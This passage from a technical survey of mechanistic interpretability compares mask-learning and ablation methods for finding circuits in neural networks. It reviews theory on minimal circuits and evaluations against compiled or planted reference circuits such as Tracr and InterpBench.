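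This is a weaker test than the one Wang and colleagues proposed, which removes many different sets of nodes from both the circuit and the model. Suppose C₁ and C₂ both depend on an earlier node N. A circuit made of N and C₁ performs the task, and the remainder fails because C₂ has lost its input. This satisfies the completeness loss even though the circuit omits C₂, which the model also uses.

After training, DiscoGP deletes any remaining parts that have no path from the input or no path to the output.

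*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) also trains its mask without noise. Each node has a learned number p, and its gate is 1 if p is positive and 0 if p is negative. The backward pass replaces the slope of this step function with the slope of a sigmoid, as a surrogate gradient. After every update, the method clamps p between −1 and 1.

Clamping p between −1 and 1 keeps gates from getting stuck open or closed. At a sigmoid temperature of 1, where Gao and colleagues start their tuning, the surrogate slope is 0.25 at p = 0 and 0.197 at either limit. A gate at the limit therefore responds to the loss almost as strongly as one at the boundary, and its p is never more than 1 away from the switching point. However, the gradient is still biased. The slope of the loss with respect to a closed gate is an attribution patching score, computed in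 the current circuit instead of the full model, so it is unreliable in the same cases as those scores.

The loss is the task's cross-entropy plus a coefficient times the number of open gates, so training rewards correct answers rather than agreement with the full model. After training, Gao and colleagues use bisection to find the number of nodes at which the circuit exactly reaches a chosen loss, normally 0.15. This node count sometimes differs substantially from the one reached in training.

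Gao and colleagues also found that the binary circuits were often badly calibrated, so they fit a scale and a shift to the final logits using 16 steps of a standard optimiser. They say it is unclear whether this is principled in general. The reported loss is therefore for the circuit plus an adjustment that the original model doesn't contain. The pruning procedure is also sensitive to its settings. They ran 256 pruning jobs to tune these settings for every combination of model and task, and results were generally poor in the early rounds.

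### Measuring the full effect of a switch

If a gate is open with probability p and the other gates stay fixed, the expected loss is p·L(1) + (1 − p)·L(0). Its slope with respect to p is L(1) − L(0), the full effect of the switch. The same quantity is also the average slope of the loss over all gate values between 0 and 1:

L(1) − L(0) = ∫₀¹ L′(a) da

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) presents uniform gradient sampling, which takes the slope at a value drawn uniformly from that range. In the example with the flat ends, the slope would be zero at six draws in ten and steep at the other four, and the average would be the correct 0.5. If the probability is p = σ(θ), multiplying the sampled slope by σ′(θ) gives the update for θ.

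For a single gate, this removes the bias of the straight-through gradient. But when many gates take fractional values in the same pass, each slope is again measured on a partly blended model. Hanna and colleagues relied on the same calculus when they averaged attribution scores over five points, but they did so once, with every edge present.

### Choosing the ablation value, or learning it

These methods differ in what a closed gate lets through. Yu and colleagues favor zero ablation, arguing that other replacements keep too much of the original signal. They measured the cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way) between the original and replacement activations on each edge. On IOI, it averaged 0.996 for counterfactual ablation and 0.943 for mean ablation, compared with 0.597 when the replacement came from an unrelated sentence.

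The figures show that a circuit tested with counterfactual ablation is far from working alone, since it can use everything the two inputs share. This is not evidence that the closed edges still carry the answer, because two sentences that differ in one name should produce nearly identical activations, with the information about that name in the small remaining difference.

Haider and colleagues instead favor counterfactual ablation. They argue that zero or mean ablation pushes the model's activations outside their normal range, so pruning may learn a new solution rather than find the existing one. Counterfactual ablation avoids this and also supplies evidence for the wrong answer, which the circuit has to overcome.

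Gao and colleagues point out that counterfactual ablation can miss part of a circuit. In one of their tasks, the model must remember whether a Python variable holds a set or a string. Both inputs in a pair use the same variable name, so the method misses the part of the circuit that copies the name. Gao and colleagues instead ablate with the mean over the model's whole training distribution. Unlike the task mean that Mondorf and colleagues used, this mean does not automatically preserve a signal that is constant within the task.

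Li and Janson train the replacement itself. For a component A, they choose the constant a* that does the least damage:

a* = argmin over a of E[ L( M_A(X, a), M(X) ) ],

where M_A(X, a) is the model's output on X with A fixed at a. They start from the component's mean on the task and improve it by gradient descent. Their reasoning is that ablation can do two kinds of harm. It deletes the information that A carried about the input, which is what researchers want to measure. It can also insert false information, as when a head reports a name from a different sentence. Li and Janson call this second effect "spoofing", and an optimised constant keeps it as small as possible.

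No replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average than the constant used in optimal ablation. The expected loss of a random replacement is an average of the losses of fixed values, so it cannot be lower than the loss of the best fixed value. On IOI, for the median attention head or MLP in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation did 11% of the damage of zero ablation and 33% of the damage of mean ablation. Most of a typical component's apparent importance under zero or mean ablation therefore came from the replacement value.

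The argument applies to information about individual inputs, but not to information about the task as a whole. If a component's output is the same on every input in the dataset, that output is itself an optimal constant, so optimal ablation misses the component's contribution, just as replacing the output with its task mean does.

In the MIB benchmark, Mueller and colleagues learn one constant vector to replace each component when it is ablated. They train each vector for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the loss on held-out data has not improved for 150 steps, and then hold the vectors fixed while they search for a circuit. During training they ablate only that vector's component, but in a small circuit nearly everything else is ablated too, so a vector that does little harm in the otherwise intact model may not be the best one for the circuit.

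### How the relaxations compare

| Method | Randomness in the gates | Slope used for training | Control of final size | Step from trained mask to circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous sparsification | None | Exact for the blended model; vanishes as gates lock | Indirect, through starting values and λ | Small if β ends high enough |
| Edge Pruning | New draw at each step | Exact for the partly blended model drawn | Target during training, exact threshold afterwards | Rounds fractional gates |
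| Multi-granular pruning | New draw at each step | Exact for the partly blended model drawn | Indirect, through λ | Keeps gates more likely than not to be above zero |
| DiscoGP | New draw at each step | Biased (straight-through) | Indirect, through λ_s | Replaces random binary gates with fixed ones |
| Gao and colleagues | None after the random start | Biased (surrogate) | Exact, by searching for the size that meets a target loss | None, except that the search may change the size |

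Randomness makes each slope noisier, because the value of one component depends on which others happen to be open. But it can help when a model contains duplicates. In the OR model, C₁ matters only when C₂ is closed, and random gates sometimes close C₂. Once training has made C₁ reliably open, though, C₂ stops affecting the loss and the penalty closes it, so noise alone does not produce a complete circuit.

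The choice of rounding rule can also change which components are in the circuit. A hard concrete gate with log α = −1 has a value of 0.22 once the noise is removed. A threshold of 0.5 turns this gate off, but the rule used by Haider and colleagues turns it on, because at their temperature of 0.66 it keeps any gate with log α above about −1.58. The same trained mask would therefore give two different circuits, and a faithfulness score for the fractional mask would not measure the faithfulness of either. DiscoGP has a version of this problem even though its gates are binary throughout. A gate that ends at l = 0.1 is open on only 52% of draws, yet the final circuit has to include it always or never.

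Gao and colleagues tried pruning with hard concrete gates and could not beat their step-function masks. This comparison is direct, but it was made on unusual models in which most weights are zero. Edge Pruning and DiscoGP differ in their gates, losses, ablation values and units, so we can't tell from their scores alone which relaxation is better.

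## What theory says about finding the smallest faithful circuit

All of these methods try to make a faithful circuit small, but "smallest" has several meanings, and some are much harder to satisfy than others. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four. Its example is a toy model with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six nodes. Node v₁ outputs x₂, v₂ and v₃ both output x₁, v₄ and v₅ both output x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ always outputs 0. The model combines all six outputs by XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. Equal outputs cancel in pairs, so the model outputs x₂.

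| Kind of minimality | What it requires of a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cardinal (global) | No faithful circuit anywhere has fewer components | v₁ |
| Subset | No smaller part of the circuit is faithful | v₂, v₄ |
| Local | Removing any single component breaks faithfulness | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Quasi | Removing some particular component breaks faithfulness | All six nodes |

The third row shows the weakness of testing one component at a time. Removing v₂ alone leaves the x₁ from v₃ with nothing to cancel it, and the same happens the other way round. Both look essential, yet removing them together leaves v₁, which is faithful. (Hadad and colleagues give the first five nodes as their quasi-minimal circuit, but removing any one of those five changes the output, so that circuit is also locally minimal.)

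Practical tests often check only local minimality. In *Explaining the Explainer*, van Breda and Acar (2026) isolated 28 circuits for operators such as sin and log in a transformer that turns numerical data into equations. They call a circuit minimal if ablating any one of its components lowers performance by a set amount. This test doesn't show whether two components could be removed together.

### Which circuits are hard to find

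Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, worked out how hard these searches are for multilayer perceptrons, networks made only of fully connected layers. They treat each neuron as a node and require a faithful circuit to reproduce the model's output on its own.

Deciding whether a model has a faithful circuit of at most u neurons is NP-complete, even if the circuit has to match the model on only one input. One can check a proposed circuit quickly by running it, but every known algorithm for finding one takes time that, in the worst case, grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the network. If the circuit has to match the model on every possible input, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which complexity theorists believe is harder still. Even checking a proposed circuit then requires showing that no possible input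 is a counterexample.

The problem stays intractable even when the network is shallow and the circuit is small. Approximation does not help much. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit whose size is within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum, or within an arbitrarily small percentage of it. These results do not rule out an efficient algorithm whose circuits are always at most, say, ten times the minimum size.

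The problem is also hard when the circuit must be subset-minimal as well as within a size limit. Adolfi and colleagues list the version without the size limit as open. Checking for redundancy is hard too. Deciding whether the model's output on one input stays the same no matter which k or fewer neurons are removed from a given group is coNP-complete, though feasible when the group is small.

These are worst-case results, and trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the experimental evidence so far is against it.

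A quasi-minimal circuit for a given input is easy to find with a binary search. The search puts the components in some order and switches off the first half. If the circuit is still faithful, the search switches off half of the rest. Otherwise, it restores half of those it just removed. It ends with a circuit that is faithful but would stop being faithful if the next component in the order were removed. For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, this takes about 15 tests. However, the circuit can be very large, and may even be the whole model if the first component in the order is essential.

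A single pass that tests every component once, as ACDC does, needs 32,491 tests and is only guaranteed to reach a quasi-minimal circuit at some point along the way. A component that had to stay when it was tested may become removable after others are gone. Repeating the pass until no component can be removed guarantees local minimality, but could take up to 528 million tests. ACDC itself has a weaker guarantee than this scheme, because it limits how much each removal may add to the divergence but not the total.

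### Circuits with proofs

The single pass always ends in a subset-minimal circuit if the faithfulness test is what Hadad and colleagues call monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Suppose the final circuit C contained a smaller faithful circuit C′, and take a component c that is in C but not in C′. When the pass tested c, the other remaining components included all of C′, so by monotonicity they formed a faithful circuit. The pass would then have removed c, which contradicts c being in C.

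Ordinary faithfulness tests are not monotonic. A counterexample from the same paper is a model that outputs ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x, with one node for each term. ReLU(x) is x for positive x and 0 otherwise. The last node alone is faithful for x between 0 and 1. Adding either ReLU node alone makes the circuit unfaithful, and adding both makes it faithful again.

Hadad and colleagues obtain monotonicity with a stricter test. The circuit must match the model, to within a tolerance, on every input in a continuous region and for any values of the switched-off components that some input in the same or a larger region produces. Switching a component back on then only narrows the set of cases in which the circuit has to match the model. The proof also requires the activations of different components to combine freely, so that if one input gives a component the value p and another input gives a second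 component the value q, some single input gives both. Duplicated components violate this condition because, for example, two nodes that both compute ReLU(x) always have the same value.

Monotonicity also gives a way to find the smallest faithful circuit. If switching off a set of components breaks the full model, that set is a "blocking set", and every faithful circuit must contain at least one of its members. The smallest collection that includes a member of every blocking set is a smallest faithful circuit. Finding this collection is an NP-complete problem, but good solvers exist for it. Solving it for only the small blocking sets still gives a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit.

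Hadad and colleagues test whether a circuit matches the model over a whole region of inputs. They feed the circuit and the model the same input, and a verification program checks whether any input in the region makes their outputs differ by more than the tolerance. They tested small image classifiers, using neurons as components in a model of handwritten digits and convolutional filters in three others. The certified circuits contained 7 to 30 components on average and took 3 to 50 minutes each. Searches that tested only sampled inputs finished in under half a second and found circuits of similar size, but only 10% to 47% of those circuits stayed within the tolerance over the whole region.

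Certifying circuits against a continuous range of ablation values took up to 90 minutes on average. Circuits found with ordinary zero or mean ablation passed that test between 33% and 63% of the time. The minimality experiments listed blocking sets of up to three components. Some circuits found in a single pass were exactly as small as the lower bound on circuit size, which proves that no smaller circuit would work. This kind of verification is still difficult for transformers, and the method has not been applied to language models.

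### Redundancy and cancellation

Gradient training of a mask carries none of these guarantees. Two small examples show how it can go wrong.

Take a model with two nodes, whose gates are a and b, and let the output be 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). This is a smooth version of the OR model, and with both nodes on it outputs 1. If the loss is the shortfall from 1, training minimises

J = (1 − a)(1 − b) + λ(a + b),

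and the slopes are

∂J/∂a = λ − (1 − b) and ∂J/∂b = λ − (1 − a).

Each gate opens as long as the other is below 1 − λ. Two gates that start at the same low value have equal slopes, so they rise together to 1 − λ, where both slopes are zero. This is a saddle point, because J increases if the gates move in the same direction and decreases if they move apart. With λ = 0.1, J is 0.19 at the saddle but only 0.1 with one node on and the other off. Gradient descent cannot reach that lower value while the gates remain exactly equal. Rounding then turns both nodes on, so the circuit is complete but not minimal.

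The outcome changes if the gates start at slightly different values. Suppose a starts at 0.51 and b at 0.50. With small steps, both rise at first. Gate b peaks at about 0.81 as a passes 0.9, then falls to 0 while a goes to 1. The resulting circuit is minimal but not complete, and it contains a's node rather than b's only because a started 0.01 higher.

Continuous sparsification has no randomness to break a tie between two exact duplicates whose gates start at the same value, so it would keep both. Neurons in a trained model are rarely exact duplicates, and their gradients will usually differ enough to separate the gates, unless both gates lock open first.

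Cancellation causes a different problem. Suppose five nodes contribute +4, −3, +2, −2 and +1 to the output, for a total of 2. Under zero ablation, three smaller circuits are faithful: +2 alone, +4 with −2, and +4 with −3 and +1. The smallest omits the largest contributor and shares no node with the other two. A search that removes one node at a time, and must stay faithful at each step, finds none of the three because removing any single node from the full model changes the total.

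The one-node circuit also passes the usual tests of completeness. Without it, the rest of the model outputs 4 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 0, so the remainder cannot do the task. If we remove the +2 node from both the circuit and the model, as Wang and colleagues propose, both output 0. Yet the other four nodes do affect the output, since the model would output 5 without the −3 node. Testing more inputs can expose the omission if the four contributions cancel on only some inputs, but we have to compare outputs on each input, because an average over inputs can hide it.

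Fractional gates add to the problem. If the loss is the squared error, training can produce 2 with the lowest penalty by opening the +4 gate halfway, which adds a penalty of λ/2, compared with λ for the +2 node. Rounding that half-open gate changes the output to either 4 or 0. Raising β pushes gates away from such values, but it doesn't guarantee that the result is the smallest faithful circuit, or even a faithful one.

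Researchers can add the weaker guarantees after training. If the rounded circuit is faithful enough, they can make it locally minimal by testing its components one at a time and removing those it doesn't need, until no single one can be removed without making the circuit too unfaithful. This takes much less computation than running the same procedure on the full model, because few components are left to test.

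### Why switching parts off and on reveals different edges

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) generalises the redundancy example by sorting the edges that enter a node into three patterns, named after the logic gates AND, OR and ADDER. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and an ADDER gate sums them.

Researchers can test an edge in two directions. "Noising" starts from the intact model on the original input and switches edges off. "Denoising" starts from a run on the counterfactual input and switches edges on, by restoring their original activations. With two inputs, a and b, changing one edge has these effects on the output:

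| Logic gate | Output | Both on, switch one off | Both off, switch one on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ab | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| OR | 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| ADDER | a + b | 2 → 1 | 0 → 1 |

Noising therefore reveals AND and ADDER edges, while denoising reveals OR and ADDER edges. Most circuit searches, including the learned masks described so far, use noising. With noising, attribution patching misses both edges of an OR gate. Mask training usually keeps one of them, because it measures their slopes while the mask is partly open, where the slopes are not zero. Chen, Zhu and colleagues confirmed this pattern in a one-layer toy transformer. The search order determined which OR edge ACDC kept, and the mask's starting values determined which one Edge Pruning kept.

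They use these patterns to derive the smallest set of edges for each goal. The most faithful circuit needs every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate. The most complete circuit needs every OR and ADDER edge but only one edge from each AND gate, because removing one input is enough to disable an AND gate. "Complete" here has the weaker sense used in DiscoGP's completeness loss, which is that the rest of the model fails without the circuit.

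The rule for ADDER gates assumes that all inputs push in the same direction. The five-node example is also a sum, but one of its five edges is enough for perfect faithfulness. Chen, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme does not capture XOR, the operation in the six-node model.

Their remedy is to search in both directions at once, by adding the two divergences:

D(model ‖ circuit) on the original input + D(model ‖ circuit) on the counterfactual input.

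In the second term, the edges outside the circuit carry activations from the original input. On GPT-2 small, the combined search found circuits about as faithful as those found by noising alone with the same number of edges. Removing the combined search's circuits from the model did more damage than removing the noising circuits, on IOI and two other tasks. The results also varied less between random seeds. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, the combined objective reduced the average number of differences between two Edge Pruning masks by about 90. This fits the idea that arbitrary choices among OR edges cause some of the variation.

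Chen, Zhu and colleagues label edges by running the two searches separately. Edges found only by noising count as AND, edges found only by denoising as OR, and edges found by both as ADDER. The two circuits need comparable sizes, because a circuit that is too small will miss ADDER edges, which then look like AND or OR edges. In one OR example, the receiving node's effect on the output was 0.28 with both edges on, 0.27 with either one off and 0 with both off. This is the expected pattern, but the labelling had already selected edges that behave in roughly this way. Comparison with the hand-made IOI circuit provides more independent evidence. OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, as expected of backups, and AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions.

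### Whether a model has only one explanation

Even a subset-minimal circuit may not be unique. The six-node XOR model has five: v₁ alone, and each pairing of v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations a trained network can have, using networks small enough to check exhaustively.

Their first network computes XOR from two inputs through two hidden layers of three neurons. They ran every possible circuit as a separate network, and 85 gave the right answer on all the validation data. For each of these, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates whose values always agreed with the neurons' activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such readings each, or about 45,500 in total.

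They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that might implement it. A match counted only if changing an intermediate value in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network always led to the same output. They found 159 perfect matches across two candidate algorithms for XOR, with at least one for each. So causal tests on internal values, though stricter than comparing outputs, did not settle which algorithm the network used.

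As the width of the hidden layers rose from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, even though Méloux and colleagues examined only circuits that left out more than 30% of the components. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of readings, but only up to about four functions. Choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation, and Méloux and colleagues question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different account.

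A circuit counted toward the 85 if it gave the right answers. Many learned masks instead have to match the model's output probabilities, and some of the 85 circuits would probably fail that test. The total also includes circuits that contain smaller faithful ones, so it is not a count of minimal circuits.

In a larger example, a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers. Each can be attached to the intact earlier layers, so the whole network has at least 3,209 circuits. But the part they searched contains only 21 of the network's about 117,000 connections, so these circuits could be almost identical. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) address the more troubling case of faithful circuits that barely overlap.

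One counterexample in a small network is enough to show that a criterion fails to guarantee a unique explanation, but it does not show how often a language model has several very different circuits for the same task. Méloux and colleagues accept this limit, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to explain why. They also point out that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a model's behaviour. It matters a great deal to someone who reads a learned mask as a description of how the model computes, because a faithful and minimal mask may be one of several that would have passed the same tests.

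## Tests on models whose circuit is known in advance

A mask can be faithful and small without matching the parts the model uses, so researchers also run their searches on models whose circuit they already know. They get such a model by compiling a program into weights, or by training a network to implement a chosen circuit. Some have instead used ordinary language models and compared their results with circuits that earlier researchers described by hand, which they treated as correct.

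### Programs compiled into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler for RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Attention heads implement the operations that compare positions with each other and average a value over those that match. MLPs implement the operations that apply a function at each position separately. The compiler gives each variable its own coordinates in the residual stream, then sets the weights so that each head or MLP reads only the variables it needs and writes only its own result.

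In the model that computes the proportion of "x" characters so far, an MLP writes 1 at every "x" and 0 elsewhere, and a head in the next layer averages these values up to the current position. The other components are not used. But different programs can compute the same function, so the known circuit is specific to the program. The list-reversing program that Bhaskar and colleagues compiled produced a three-layer model, while the one that Mondorf and colleagues wrote produced a four-layer model.

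Mondorf and colleagues tested their version of continuous sparsification on four of their string-editing operations, which they compiled with Tracr into models that work on sequences of length four. Copy returns the string unchanged, reverse flips the order of its symbols, swap exchanges the first and last symbols, and echo repeats the last symbol. The neuron counts below are based on two modules per layer, each with one gate per coordinate of its output.

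| Program | Layers | Hidden size | Neurons to gate | Accuracy of the compiled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1 | 15 | 30 | 100% |
| Reverse | 4 | 37 | 296 | 100% |
| Echo | 4 | 46 | 368 | 42% |
| Swap | 6 | 74 | 888 | 100% |

They trained every mask with λ = 10⁻⁴, β_max = 200 and a learning rate of 0.001, for 200 epochs on echo and 50 on the others. On copy, reverse and swap, the masks recovered the compiled circuit neuron for neuron. The compiled echo program is wrong more often than right, and its circuit reproduced that behaviour with full faithfulness, as it should, because the loss compares the circuit with the model rather than with the correct answer. The main text claims perfect recovery of neurons for all four programs, but the appendix claims it only for the three that work.

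The exact match has one exception. Mondorf and colleagues left the start-of-sequence token out of their pruning. In reverse and swap, the first attention module is active only at that token, so the masks removed the module. Removing it does not reduce faithfulness if ablation skips the start token, but the mask still omits a module that is active in the compiled model.

The result is more impressive than it may look, because every gate began at s = 1.0 and training had to push each unneeded gate a long way to close it. On the trained model, Mondorf and colleagues tried starting values of only 0, 0.05 and 0.2. However, closing unneeded gates is easier in a compiled model. An unused neuron always outputs zero, which is also its ablation value, so only the size penalty acts on its gate. In a trained model, nearly every neuron does something on some input.

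The search was also small, since the copy model has only about a billion (2³⁰) possible masks, few enough to try them all. Mondorf and colleagues extracted the correct circuits as the sets of active neurons, which anyone could list by running the compiled model and noting which activations are ever nonzero. The test therefore shows that the optimisation works when only the useful neurons are active, but not whether a mask would pick out the right neurons among thousands that are all active.

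Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning with zero ablation on the "x"-proportion model and a list-reversing model, and recovered every edge of both circuits. The proportion model took 720 training steps. The reversing model was harder because it was "easy to end up not regularizing enough or overdoing it." They solved this by training for 6,000 steps and setting the target kept fraction to −0.02, which no circuit could meet, compared with 0.08 for the proportion model. With a compiled model, researchers can spot a few extra edges by comparing the result with the known circuit. They have no such check on a language model, so a slightly too lenient setting could go unnoticed.

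### Circuits described by hand

Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with a learned mask on compiled models and language models. For the language models, they used circuits that researchers had described by hand as the reference. The mask came from subnetwork probing, a method that Cao, Sanh and Rush introduced in 2021 to find linguistic information inside a model. It uses hard concrete gates. Conmy and colleagues changed the method so that it gates activations instead of weights, allows counterfactual ablation, and minimises the same metric as ACDC. They also tested head importance scores, which rank nodes by essentially the absolute value of their attribution patching score.

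Each method has a setting that makes its circuits larger or smaller. For each setting, Conmy and colleagues calculated the share of the reference circuit that the search found (the true-positive rate) and the share of everything else that it wrongly included (the false-positive rate). Plotting one against the other gives a curve, and the area under it is 1 for a method that can separate the two groups perfectly. These are the areas with counterfactual ablation:

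| Task | Metric minimised | ACDC, edges | Mask, edges | Importance scores, edges | ACDC, nodes | Mask, nodes | Importance scores, nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python documentation | KL | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 | 0.950 | 0.928 | 0.881 |
| Later year | KL | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 | 0.890 | 0.827 | 0.642 |
| IOI | KL | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 | 0.880 | 0.842 | 0.668 |
| Python documentation | Task metric | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 | 0.938 | 0.941 | 0.889 |
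| Later year | Task metric | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 | 0.766 | 0.811 | 0.631 |
| IOI | Task metric | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 | 0.777 | 0.797 | 0.728 |
| Proportion of "x" (Tracr) | Squared error | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 | 0.750 | 0.818 | 0.909 |
| Reverse (Tracr) | Squared error | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 | 0.312 | 0.375 | 0.750 |

With the KL divergence as the metric, ACDC scored higher than the mask on all three language tasks, by about 0.05 on edges. Part of that gap may arise because the mask's gates were on nodes. Conmy and colleagues counted every edge between two surviving nodes as part of the mask's circuit, so the mask could not remove an edge while keeping both of its nodes. With the task metrics, the mask scored higher than ACDC on edges for two of the three language tasks and on nodes for all three. The mask's scores were also less sensitive to the choice of metric. On the later-year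 task, switching to the task metric lowered ACDC's edge score from 0.853 to 0.461 but hardly changed the mask's.

The mask was much more sensitive to the ablation value. When Conmy and colleagues switched to zero ablation and kept the KL divergence, its edge scores fell to 0.428 on Python documentation, 0.163 on the later-year task and 0.486 on IOI. ACDC scored 0.906, 0.701 and 0.539 on the same tasks. But the reference circuits came from work that mostly used mean or counterfactual ablation. A circuit that works under zero ablation may need different parts, so the mask's low scores don't necessarily mean it failed to find one.

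ACDC shows the opposite pattern on the compiled models, where it did poorly with counterfactual ablation but recovered both circuits perfectly with zero ablation. For the proportion model, Miller and colleagues traced the problem to a reference circuit that did not fit the ablation value. The paper's text also describes ACDC as the best method on the reversing model, but the importance scores do far better in its table.

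Conmy and colleagues joined the points on each ROC curve with pessimistic steps instead of straight lines, so an area of 0.2 doesn't mean that a method is worse than random guessing, which usually scores 0.5. With these steps, a method that kept a random half of the edges, and had no other setting, would score only 0.25. A method can also have a high area and still make many errors. The IOI reference circuit has 1,041 edges out of about 32,000, so a false-positive rate of 1% would add about 300 wrong ones.

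A bigger problem is that the reference circuits may be wrong. Conmy and colleagues say that these circuits probably include unnecessary edges and miss important ones. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) checked the IOI circuit by replacing one node's activation at a time with its value on another input. Some nodes outside the circuit affected GPT-2 small's output more than some nodes inside it. The MLP in the first layer changed the output 99.9% of the time, but Wang and colleagues did not study it, so it is not in the reference circuit and a search that correctly finds it would score lower.

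Bhaskar and colleagues also compared how well Edge Pruning and ACDC recovered the nodes of circuits that researchers had described by hand. Edge Pruning did slightly better on IOI and slightly worse on the later-year task. They put little weight on either result, because the researchers who described these circuits tested one ablation at a time and could have missed interactions. For tasks like these, they prefer to measure faithfulness directly. That avoids relying on unreliable circuit descriptions, but it again leaves open whether a faithful mask has found what the model uses.

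### Trained models with a planted circuit

Gupta and colleagues tried to get a reliable answer key without the artificial weights of a compiled model. They took a compiled model, assigned each of its heads and MLPs to a head or MLP in a new, larger transformer, and trained the new model to use those parts in the same way. Training repeatedly draws two inputs, b and s, and lowers three losses:

1. Replace a circuit node's activation on b with its activation on s, in both models. The new model's output should match the compiled model's.
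2. Replace the activation of a node outside the circuit in the same way. The new model should still give the right answer for b.
3. Run the new model on b without any replacement. It should give the right answer.

Earlier work had used the first and third losses. Without the second, nodes outside the circuit could take part in the computation. Suppose the model should output 3x + 2, and the circuit is a single node that computes it. Two other nodes could add x and −x. The answer would always be correct, and replacing the circuit node's activation would have the expected effect. But if one of the extra nodes received its value from s, the two would no longer cancel, and the second loss would penalise the difference.

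The InterpBench benchmark contains 85 models based on Tracr programs and one based on a simplified IOI circuit. Gupta and colleagues ran their main evaluation on 16 of the Tracr-based models. The weights of these 16 models are distributed much like those of ordinarily trained models, whereas most weights in a compiled model are zero. Counterfactually ablating any single node outside the circuit changed no more than 9% of the outputs in any of the 16.

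The planted circuits are less certain under other ablation values. In one model, setting a single outside node to zero changed every output. Removing all the outside nodes together also greatly reduced accuracy in some models, especially those that output a number. In one of these, only 28.9% of the circuit's outputs were within 0.1 of the correct value. Gupta and colleagues accept that their circuits may not be "entirely true", but point out that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. The second loss replaces only one outside node at a time, so it can miss effects that appear when several are replaced at once.

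Gupta and colleagues then scored five search methods by how well they recovered the planted edges. ACDC beat subnetwork probing with gates on nodes (p ≈ 0.0004), with an effect size of 0.742, so a randomly chosen ACDC score would be higher than a randomly chosen score from node-level probing about 74% of the time. ACDC also did significantly better than subnetwork probing with gates on edges, but by less. Attribution patching with averaged slopes did not differ significantly from either edge-level probing or ACDC. Gupta and colleagues conclude that it is as good as ACDC, but a comparison over 16 models could easily miss a real difference.

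They suggest that the masks did poorly because these models have very small gradients, perhaps as a result of training until every intervention gave the right output. This could explain why plain attribution patching, which measures slopes only in the intact model, also did badly. It explains the masks' results less well, because mask training measures slopes at points between the natural and ablated activations. The averaged version of attribution patching does the same and did not do badly. For the node mask, the mismatch between gating nodes and scoring edges is at least as plausible a cause. Neither this comparison nor the one by Conmy and colleagues included continuous sparsification.

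Planting a circuit in this way also removes redundancy. If a head outside the circuit acted as a backup for a circuit head, replacing the circuit head's activation would not change the output in the way the compiled model requires, and the first loss would penalise the backup. This training would remove backup heads like those that made IOI hard to describe in GPT-2 small. A masking method that keeps only one copy of a duplicated mechanism would not score worse on these models, or on a Tracr program written without duplicates, because they contain no duplicated mechanisms.

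The models are also very small, and each carries out only one algorithm. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that cannot find the right circuit in them will not find faithful circuits in the largest language models. But if their own explanation of the small gradients is correct, a method could fail on these models because of how they were trained and still work on ordinary ones.

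## Fidelity against size in a trained string-editing model

In an ordinary trained model, the correct neurons aren't known, so researchers can't check a mask against them. They can still measure how a circuit's faithfulness changes with its size, run the circuit on other tasks and compare it with other circuits. Mondorf and colleagues did all three on their string-editing model, using masks found by continuous sparsification.

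The tasks come from PCFG SET, a dataset that *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) introduced to study how networks combine simple operations. Six of its ten operations edit a single string:

| Operation | Output for A1 B1 C1 D1 |
|---|---|
| copy | A1 B1 C1 D1 |
| echo | A1 B1 C1 D1 D1 |
| repeat | A1 B1 C1 D1 A1 B1 C1 D1 |
| reverse | D1 C1 B1 A1 |
| swap | D1 B1 C1 A1 |
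| shift | B1 C1 D1 A1 |

The other four take two strings separated by a comma. Append writes the first and then the second, and prepend writes them in the opposite order. Remove_first outputs only the second string, and remove_second only the first. Operations can be nested, so "echo remove_first D K , E F" gives "E F F".

Mondorf and colleagues trained a 58-million-parameter encoder-decoder on about 83,000 examples covering all ten operations and their combinations. The encoder reads the input, and the decoder writes the output one token at a time, using cross-attention to access the encoder's output. For each operation, they then generated 16,000 training and 4,000 test examples that apply only that operation, once or several times. The main results use mean ablation, with each neuron's mean taken over all of the task's inputs and token positions.

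Their faithfulness score, one minus the normalised Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares the circuit's output distribution y_m with the full model's y_M:

F = 1 − [D(y_m ‖ y_avg) + D(y_M ‖ y_avg)] / (2 log 2), where y_avg = (y_m + y_M)/2

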